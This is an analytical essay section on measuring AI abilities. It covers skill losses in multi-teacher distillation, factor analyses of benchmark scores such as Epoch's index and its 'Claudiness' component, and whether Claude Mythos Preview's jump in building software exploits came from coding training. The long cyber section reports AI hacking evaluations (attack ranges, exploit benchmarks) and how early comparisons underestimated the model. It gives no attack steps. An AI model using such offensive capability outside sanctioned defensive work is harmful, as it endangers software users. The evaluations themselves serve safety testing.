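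Creative writing shows a different kind of loss. The student already scored 90.1 and needed no teacher, and Xiaomi lists no specialist for writing, but the score fell to 86.2 after distillation. This drop is more a warning sign than proof of damage, because Xiaomi's report gives no margins of error and the score for hard prompts from the same benchmark rose by 4.1 points.

Only the search teacher is labelled in the table as a product of SFT, which may explain why it was hard to learn from. Reinforcement learning tends to keep a specialist close to the model it started from, while SFT can move it much further away. Experiments at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, suggest that this distance makes a specialist harder to learn from. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists from one 35-billion-parameter model, using large-scale SFT followed by reinforcement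 learning. The specialists scored 3.57 points higher than the student on average. Plain multi-teacher distillation recovered only 30% of that gain, and the student's score on business agent tasks fell from 72.90 to 69.26, even though the specialist it was learning from scored 74.56.

A fuller recipe recovered 97% and raised the agent score to 74.30. The team first averaged the parameters of the student and all the specialists, so that distillation began closer to every teacher. They chose prompts that a specialist could solve and the student could not, gave each field equal weight, and added a frozen copy of the averaged model as another teacher to limit drift. They then ran a short final stage that focused on the fields still behind.

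The distance between student and teacher can't fully explain why the plain method failed. Before training, the student's likely next tokens overlapped less with the general-reasoning specialist's than with the agent specialist's (68.8% against 75.8%), yet the general-reasoning score rose slightly. Most of the benchmarks are internal to Kuaishou, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. However, *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) also found that some teachers' skills can be hard to recover through distillation, and that the student's starting point strongly affects the result.

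### A regression that OpenAI admitted

At a meeting for developers in January 2026, a questioner raised complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was hard to read. "I think we just screwed that up," replied Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI screwed up the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2*. He said the company had deliberately put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, and that he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5, an earlier model.

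*Introducing GPT-5.2*, OpenAI's launch post, gives evidence of progress in the fields the company had concentrated on. It quotes the head of a coding-software company calling the model the largest advance in agentic coding since GPT-5, and reports that answers containing errors were 30% less common than with the previous version.

Altman's remarks show that OpenAI chose to put coding ahead of writing and that users noticed the result, but not that coding training damaged the model's writing. The model may have received too little training in writing, and GPT-4.5 may have had other advantages. Determining whether the model lost writing ability or was never trained enough in it would require comparing the same model before and after the coding stage.

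### Where losses can hide

Developers can prevent much of the damage, but they have to decide in advance which skills to protect. A specialist teacher protects skills in its own field. For fields without a specialist, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher, according to Liang and colleagues, but someone still has to collect prompts from those fields. The usual measures of success also cover only the skills chosen in advance. Kuaishou's 97% recovery rate, for example, covers the six fields that had a specialist, so a model could achieve it while getting worse at translation or legal advice.

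With these pipelines, a model may do well in mathematics, bug repair, search and customer service because its developer ran a separate project for each and then combined the results. Good scores in those fields are then weak evidence of its ability in a field that had no project, so an outside evaluator should look for losses there first. The best check would be to compare the final model with the student before distillation, as in Xiaomi's creative-writing result, but outsiders can't do this if the company releases only the final model.

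## Do benchmark scores reflect one general ability or many separately trained ones?

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. One ability may underlie all these tasks, or developers may simply train for many tasks at once, as Xiaomi and Kuaishou do with their separate specialists. Evaluators need to know which, because a few tests can predict how a model will do on untested tasks if one ability underlies every score, but not if developers train each skill separately.

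### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and few models are tested on exactly the same ones, so their average scores are hard to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach. Google DeepMind funded the research and some of its staff took part, but Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product.

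Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. A logistic (S-shaped) curve links them to the score the model should get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

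| Model's ability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

For a model with an ability of 150, α(*C* − *D*) on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, is 0.08 × 4.6, or 0.368, and the formula gives a score of 59%. A ten-point rise in ability raises the score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, by more than twice as much as on WeirdML.

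In practice, a program starts with the known scores and searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all of them. It doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the formula doesn't build in an upward trend. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues looked for a single best fit, while the current version calculates a range of plausible values for each model and reports the average. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

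### The evidence for one dimension

ECI assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but the formula fitted the scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, and the 12 largest ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, even though those benchmarks covered science questions, programming, mathematics and games. A model's score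 on this component is therefore close to a plain average of its results.

Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Epoch's page is inconsistent about the number of benchmarks (17 or 15) and about which figure is for pairs within a category and which is for pairs across categories. Epoch AI's newsletter gives 15 benchmarks, with a median of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. These figures are also more plausible, because two mathematics tests should agree more closely than a mathematics test and a coding test. The small gap means that a model's rank on one test predicts its rank on a test in another field almost as well as its rank on a second test in the same field.

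Other researchers have found an even stronger first component. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation among the 96 model configurations with complete results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but it used data from the same leaderboard, so the two results are not independent. In people, the general factor accounts for only 40 to 50% of the variation in test performance, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

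These percentages depend heavily on how similar the tests are, so a larger one doesn't mean that the models have a more general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a first component that explains 90% of the variance in five text-only tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and short programs. Epoch's figure of about half comes from a much more varied collection that also includes video, computer use and games.

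### The dimension that Epoch calls "Claudiness"

Epoch's second component gives high scores to models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. These are its seven largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
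| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The component is unrelated to overall ability by design, so strong and weak models can score similarly on it.

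The result is only borderline significant, because when Epoch compared its components with those from random data of the same shape, the second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern by comparing actual scores with the scores ECI's formula predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at repairing software on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The two analyses used largely the same data, so Ho and colleagues' analysis adds little independent support. But the pattern matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents, which makes it less likely to be pure chance.

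### One deep ability, or many bought separately?

Epoch describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each need their own work, and developers fund work on all of them because customers want them all.

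AI history has examples of both narrow and general ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained on ordinary web text and outperformed programs built for particular language tasks.

Correlations between benchmark scores aren't enough to show whether the scores reflect one general ability or many separately trained ones, because both can produce the same correlations. Suppose a developer has separate teams for mathematics, coding and vision, and no team's work helps another's. If each team adds ten points a year to its own score, the three scores will correlate perfectly across the developer's models.

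Krakauer makes a related distinction, borrowed from research on human intelligence, between a general factor as a statistical pattern and as a cause. Some psychologists accept the pattern but think tests correlate because each one draws on many small mental processes, some of which other tests also use. Language models could have overlapping skills too, since reading instructions carefully helps with both a spreadsheet and a bug report.

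Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch calls this pattern "Claudiness" and counts it as slight evidence for the "contingent world", in which abilities are trained separately. It considers heavy spending on training environments for particular industries stronger evidence, because companies would have less reason to buy them if one general ability improved performance on everything. But a company might also buy varied environments because variety improves that general ability, so the spending doesn't settle the question either.

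One way to separate the explanations is to check whether scores on a test unlike anything in the models' training follow the general component. Outsiders would find it hard to choose such a test because they don't know what the models trained on. Benchmarks that top models fail also attract more attention, which could make unusual tests look less correlated than they are.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) treats the cause of the correlations as an open question. It reports two results that favour some shared ability. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers are unlikely to have used in later-stage training. They also do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones on MirrorCode, a benchmark that requires them to produce whole software packages. Both results show that models can apply reasoning to unfamiliar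 material. However, neither involves work that is hard to grade automatically, and Epoch says it is less clear how far the gains extend to such work.

Training experiments offer a more direct test. If benchmark scores reflected one general ability, training a model only on software repair would also raise its scores in mathematics, vision and law, whereas if the abilities were entirely separate, only the software score would rise. In experiments so far, the gains have been mostly in related fields, with some losses elsewhere. These results fit partly overlapping abilities better than either extreme.

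These experiments changed only the last stage of training, though. Adding parameters and pre-training text may raise nearly every score together, while later training on particular tasks may change scores separately. If so, a large first component would reflect a real common cause, but it wouldn't imply that more coding training will improve anything besides coding.

### Newer models are better at almost everything

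The general component also depends on which models researchers compare. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). A correlation across those six years is little help to a user choosing between two models from the same month, who needs to know whether benchmarks agree about those two.

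Zhu measured this effect by removing the part of each benchmark's scores that release date could predict. The first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7, so the drop could be zero or very large. The adjustment also removes real progress, since later models had better data and methods. At most, the result shows how strongly benchmark scores correlate after accounting for release date.

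Model size can have the same effect. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the dominant factor among open models seemed to be a proxy for their number of parameters. Zhu reports that removing the influence of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. The correlations remained substantial, so neither age nor size explains all of them.

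Krakauer's comparison of models from different periods suggests that the general factor may have weakened. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among models released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived, it accounted for 64%. This could reflect specialisation, but the later group contained only four models. Top models were also approaching full marks on some of these tests by then, which leaves little variation to correlate. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

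A different problem matters more for models trained heavily on code. The ADeLe Team, which promotes its own method of measuring AI abilities, points out that factor analysis can only detect skills on which models differ. If nearly all the models in a generation have a skill, or nearly all lack it, the skill explains none of the variation between them. If every developer concentrated on coding at the same time, coding scores would rise with each generation along with everything else, and the analysis would attribute the rise to the general component. Claudiness showed up because one company had specialised differently from the others, so the analysis could miss an emphasis on coding that the whole industry shared.

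### Missing scores and the choice of tests

Most models have been tested on only a fraction of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible 6,802. ECI's formula can handle missing scores, but principal component analysis needs a complete table. Epoch therefore limited the analysis to models with at least eight scores and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. These estimates could make the data look more one-dimensional than they are. If a model is unusually bad at an untested skill, its estimated score won't show that, because the estimate comes from models that resemble it on other benchmarks.

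The choice of benchmarks also affects the factor. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in ECI, even though the questions would be the same. Likewise, adding several similar coding benchmarks would pull the general score towards coding. The ADeLe Team objects that Epoch's collection consists mostly of reasoning and mathematics, which is too narrow a range to reveal the structure of a model's abilities.

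Even the size of a gain in ECI depends on the assumption that a logistic curve relates ability to benchmark scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, notes that this curve determines how much each improvement counts. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is worth one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% is worth two. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and give different distances between models, but it would hardly change their order. ECI is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for judging how far apart they are.

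### How many abilities?

Earlier studies disagree about the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three among models from the GPT-3 era: reasoning, comprehension and next-token prediction. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at next-token prediction. The team acknowledges that three factors fitted the data rather poorly. Maimon and colleagues, whose study Zhu cites, found eight.

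| Study | Tests | Models | Factors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 | 156 | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 591 | 1 |
| Zhu | 12 | 96 | 1 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 27 | 29 | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 44 | 60 | 8 |

The studies with more tests found more factors, probably in part because a large collection has room for several tests of the same narrow skill. The studies also used different rules for counting factors. Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than random data would usually produce, while Maimon and colleagues used looser rules.

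Zhu's study shows how much the answer can depend on the rule for choosing the number of factors. Zhu tested whether four benchmarks of agent and professional work measure something separate from the other eight. Under the strict rule they did not, because the data supported only one factor. Zhu then hid each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the remaining 11 benchmarks. A plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement was larger than expected by chance with the statistical methods that fitted best, but with another family of methods the plain average did better. Three factors also improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks, so the scores seem to have more than one dimension, but the extra dimensions are not specific to professional work.

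A four-axis version of ECI appeared in 2026. It gives each model four abilities and each benchmark four weights, so that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. These are the axes, with some of the benchmarks that define them:

- fluid intelligence: abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI
- scientific knowledge and reasoning: GPQA and FrontierMath
- agentic capabilities: SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects
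- legacy question answering: older tests that most recent models have not taken

Four axes predicted held-out scores much better than one did. But the data included human groups, and most people find ARC-AGI easy and GPQA nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern. Some of the improvement may therefore come from differences between people and models.

The axes also depend on assumptions. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks had scores, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as non-experts at every skill and that a new release usually improves on its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently on the agentic axis. The analysis shows that four abilities can describe the scores usefully, but not that models have exactly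 four.

The ADeLe Team defined 18 abilities in advance instead of counting factors, and rated how much of each a question requires. It then used those ratings and a model's past results to predict which new questions the model would answer correctly. For 15 models up to OpenAI's o1, the predictions ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong in 73% to 85% of comparisons on unfamiliar tasks. The list of abilities doesn't change with each new generation of models, but the team used its own judgement to choose it.

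Agent work is the most consistent candidate for a second dimension. It appears in Epoch's second component and as an axis in the four-axis index. When Zhu adjusted for release date and forced the analysis to produce three factors, all four agent and professional benchmarks grouped on the same factor. Each result is weak evidence by itself, and the first two rely on overlapping data. But they agree with the training experiments, in which agent skills often improved together.

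### How a specialised gain disappears into an average

When a model is trained mainly on one kind of work, an average score can make a large gain in one field look like a slight improvement overall. Suppose an index is the plain average of 40 benchmarks, three of which test the same field. If a new model scores 20 points higher than the previous one on those three and the same on the other 37, the average rises by (3 × 20) / 40, or 1.5 points.

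ECI can dilute a gain much as a plain average would, so the same improvement can look small or large depending on which benchmarks are run. If all 40 benchmarks had WeirdML's slope of 0.08, similar noise and scores near 50%, one ECI point would correspond to about two percentage points on each. The new model's ECI would then rise by roughly three-quarters of a point, compared with the 20 points that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. If the model had been tested on only eight of the benchmarks, including the same three, its ECI would rise by nearly four points.

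Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its general index, the ECI, despite being very capable in their own field. It also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security, the last of which includes tests absent from the general index. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. Comparing the two scores therefore shows whether a model is unusually strong in a field, but only if Epoch has results from at least two benchmarks in that field.

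## Did the hacking skill of 2026 models come from coding training, and did general scores show it?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, largely because the model was so good at breaking into software. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic attributes the skill to general progress in coding and reasoning, not to training on attacks. If that is right, training on code can produce a dangerous ability in a related field even when no one intends it, and evaluators would need tests that can detect such abilities.

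An attacker must be able to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an outsider could misuse, and build an exploit, which is a working attack that uses the flaw. The evidence for a jump in skill is much better for building exploits than for finding vulnerabilities.

### How large was the jump?

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the test leaves out some of the browser's defences and that almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 successes are mostly repeats of a few attacks. Mythos Preview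 used four different flaws to take control, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, ran its own tests. One uses a "cyber range" called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of expert-level puzzles that require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text.

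The simulated network has no defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given a way in. However, its performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with a larger token budget might do better.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into a cyber-only version of its index to compare models over time. Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Even a three-month lead would be a clear jump for Mythos Preview, but the intervals overlap, so the index alone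 doesn't show how far apart the two models are. Developers also supplied many of the scores.

### Why early comparisons missed it

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found the two models had similar skill in attacks. Some of the tests used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI finds was close to GPT-5.5. Some people concluded from the similar results that Anthropic had exaggerated, but Anthropic's partners had received a later and much stronger version.

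AISI's first results appear to come from the early version. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 and the early version each finished in 3 of 10 attempts, while the newer version finished in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With only ten attempts each, that difference could be luck. A second range called Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, gives firmer evidence of improvement. The early version never completed it because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed the range, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

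Saturated benchmarks also hid the jump. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 hacking puzzles from a public collection called Cybench, with ten attempts at each, and every attempt succeeded. A better model could score no higher. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough when Anthropic announced the model. Two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared in the following weeks. The same two models look very different depending on the test:

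| Test | What counts as success | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Triggering a flaw from a description | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym | Running forbidden code through a given flaw within two hours | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench | Taking full control through a given browser flaw | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |

Mythos Preview seems moderately better than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, the older test, but succeeds ten times as often on ExploitGym. CyberGym requires only a crash proving that the flaw exists, which Opus 4.6 could already produce most of the time. Some of its descriptions are also too vague to identify the right flaw, and Epoch AI suspects that 83% is already close to the highest possible score. ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60 to 70% of its flaws permit a full exploit under the standard settings. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview solved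 about 27% of the possible tasks, so the test can still measure large improvements in later models.

Anthropic ran its own models on both new benchmarks, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results. Both benchmarks also use old flaws with published fixes, so a model might have learned something about them from its training text. A smaller test largely avoids this problem because it uses 12 real thefts reported after every tested model's training data ended. The thefts were from "smart contracts", programs that hold cryptocurrency. Given eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview was the only model to produce a working exploit in all 12 cases, but Anthropic also ran this test and compared only its own models.

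### Did the model also get better at finding flaws?

Flaw reports rose sharply after Anthropic's partners began using the model. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations made public and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and a large increase in searching would have found more flaws even if the model had been no better at finding them than its predecessor.

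Mythos Preview was less impressive on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools. AI-written reports had improved before then. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Stenberg describing a flood of security reports, "Many of them really good", which took hours of his day.

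The curl result doesn't settle the question, though, because curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and several AI tools had examined it before Mythos Preview did. If few flaws remained, an excellent searcher and a mediocre one would both have found almost nothing. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw.

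A fair comparison of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would give both models the same code and the same budget. The closest published test is an internal Anthropic experiment in which each model ran once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Carlini and colleagues graded the results from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes at grades 1 and 2, one at grade 3 and none higher. Mythos Preview produced 595 at grades 1 and 2, a little over twice as many, along with a handful at grades 3 and 4 and ten at grade 5.

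This suggests that the model improved at finding flaws, but much less than at exploiting them. Earlier results are consistent with this. All 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic reported were real, yet the model could exploit hardly any of them. The two skills also reinforce each other in practice. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms, which saves human reviewers much time.

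### Coding skill or training on attacks?

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have its hacking capabilities. They attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes the skill to "strong agentic coding and reasoning", and Anthropic's product page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, calls it "a direct result of that broader capability".

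A company could say that it had not "explicitly" trained a model to build exploits even if its coding tasks included repairing security flaws, or its large training mixture included a few hacking puzzles. A news summary, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, made the stronger claim that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks at all, which Anthropic's post does not say. The system card doesn't clarify whether the training included such tasks, because it describes the later stages only as "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" towards the behaviour Anthropic wants.

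There are good reasons to think coding skill could have this effect. Building an exploit is largely programming, and in experiments on other agents, training on one kind of work mostly improved similar work. Attacks also have many steps, so small gains in reliability compound, as they do in other long agent tasks. Suppose all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent. A model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would complete the range in 30% of attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 98.4% would double completions to 60%, the same change that AISI saw between the two versions. The real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can retry a failed step, but completed attacks can still rise suddenly when the underlying skill improves gradually.

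Models' hacking and programming skills were also improving at nearly the same pace before Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security, citing the research organisation METR, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks over the same period. The Decoder reports that AISI increasingly sees attack skills as a by-product of general progress.

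The rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on attacks. Nobody outside the company can confirm this, but the task suits RLVR very well. A program can check whether an attack succeeded, and there is plenty of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic already had sandboxes for training coding agents, and years of cyber tests from safety evaluations that it could have turned into training environments. A model that already programs well would also succeed often enough for the training to work.

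The pattern of gains also fits this explanation, but it is unreliable evidence. Mythos Preview improved enormously at hacking, substantially at software engineering and less in most other fields, as one would expect if Anthropic had targeted hacking. However, the hacking gain also looked moderate on CyberGym, and looked enormous only on tests that left more room for higher scores. Large gains in fields without such tests may have gone unnoticed.

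Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and continued to adjust its training afterwards. If the early cyber tests used a checkpoint of that kind, pre-training was already over, and the later version's gain came from post-training. Model size would then be a less likely explanation for that part of the improvement. The timing doesn't show whether coding practice or attack practice was responsible, since both would take place in post-training.

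Three kinds of evidence could decide the matter:

- a list of the training environments, with the share of tasks that involved finding or exploiting flaws
- exploit scores from checkpoints before and after each stage of training
- a second copy of the model, trained in the same way but without any security tasks

Outsiders have none of these, but they could test the weaker claim that coding practice alone can teach a model to build exploits. They could train an open model only on ordinary software tasks and run ExploitBench before and after. Surge AI's coding study already produced such a before-and-after pair of models, but none of the study's six benchmarks focuses on exploits. A higher ExploitBench score after training would make Anthropic's account more credible, but it wouldn't prove that the account describes what happened to Mythos Preview.

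On present evidence, coding skill was probably necessary for the models' hacking ability and may have been sufficient. Anthropic's statement is the only direct account of the training, and the company has reasons to present its models as broadly capable and to keep its methods private. Taken at face value, the statement rules out a deliberate programme of attack training, but not a modest amount of security work within the coding data.

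Strong hacking skill is no longer limited to one restricted Claude model. This could be because it comes with general progress or because attack training has become routine. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. On one set of complete attack scenarios, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. By October 2026, Anthropic was vetting security professionals for access to the advanced cyber abilities of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as well as Mythos 5.1.

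### What the general scores showed

One general index did show a jump. Anthropic's system card describes the company's own version of ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted one line to the earlier scores of its best models and another to the recent scores. With Mythos Preview included, the recent line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where it began. Mythos Preview's score was very uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to challenge it. Anthropic warns that these scores aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones.

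*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary that uses ECI to judge the jump, estimates in its text that Anthropic made half a year's normal progress in two months. That would put the model about four months ahead of the general trend, while the title's figure would put it more than six months ahead. Both figures lie within Epoch's interval of 3 to 13 months for hacking. The comparison is rough because the two trends start from different dates and groups of models, but it gives no clear sign that the hacking jump was larger than the general one.

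So an evaluator who watched only the general score would have seen that something important had changed, but not what it was. Better mathematics or office work could have produced the same rise, and neither would justify keeping a model from the public. The evaluator also couldn't have worked out from the score that the model could take full control through about half of ExploitBench's browser flaws. The general rise may include some of the hacking gain, but outsiders can't tell because they can't see how many of Anthropic's internal benchmarks involve security.

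Anthropic says it traced the general gains to specific advances by its human researchers. It withheld the details as sensitive, though it told external reviewers more. Those advances might also explain the hacking skill, but Anthropic cited them to address whether AI had begun to speed up AI research.

### Open models and the limits of a cyber score

Inferring general ability from a cyber score calls for the same caution. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the closed models of the leading American companies. It estimated that the open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn", because AISI had tested only cyber ability.

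Even within hacking, the size of the gap depends on the test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stopped because it lacked hacking knowledge or because it could not sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the gap.

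For GLM-5.2, a general comparison happens to give a similar answer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, judged its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. A larger Chinese model shows why nobody should rely on such agreement. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, did well on general benchmarks, but when AISI and CAISI tested it together, its hacking results were much weaker, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports:

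| Model | Average ExploitBench score | Full control (of 41 flaws) | Average steps on The Last Ones (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 | 11 |

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on answers from Claude, as a White House adviser has alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain plenty of programming but almost no exploits. If so, Kimi K3 would have learned to code without learning much about exploits, which counts against the idea that exploit skill follows automatically from coding skill. But nobody has proved the allegation, and a model can also score well on familiar coding benchmarks while being weaker than the American models at long, difficult programming. If that is true of Kimi K3, its poor hacking would reflect weaker coding, as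 Anthropic's account predicts.

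## When do coding and agent benchmarks overstate general ability?

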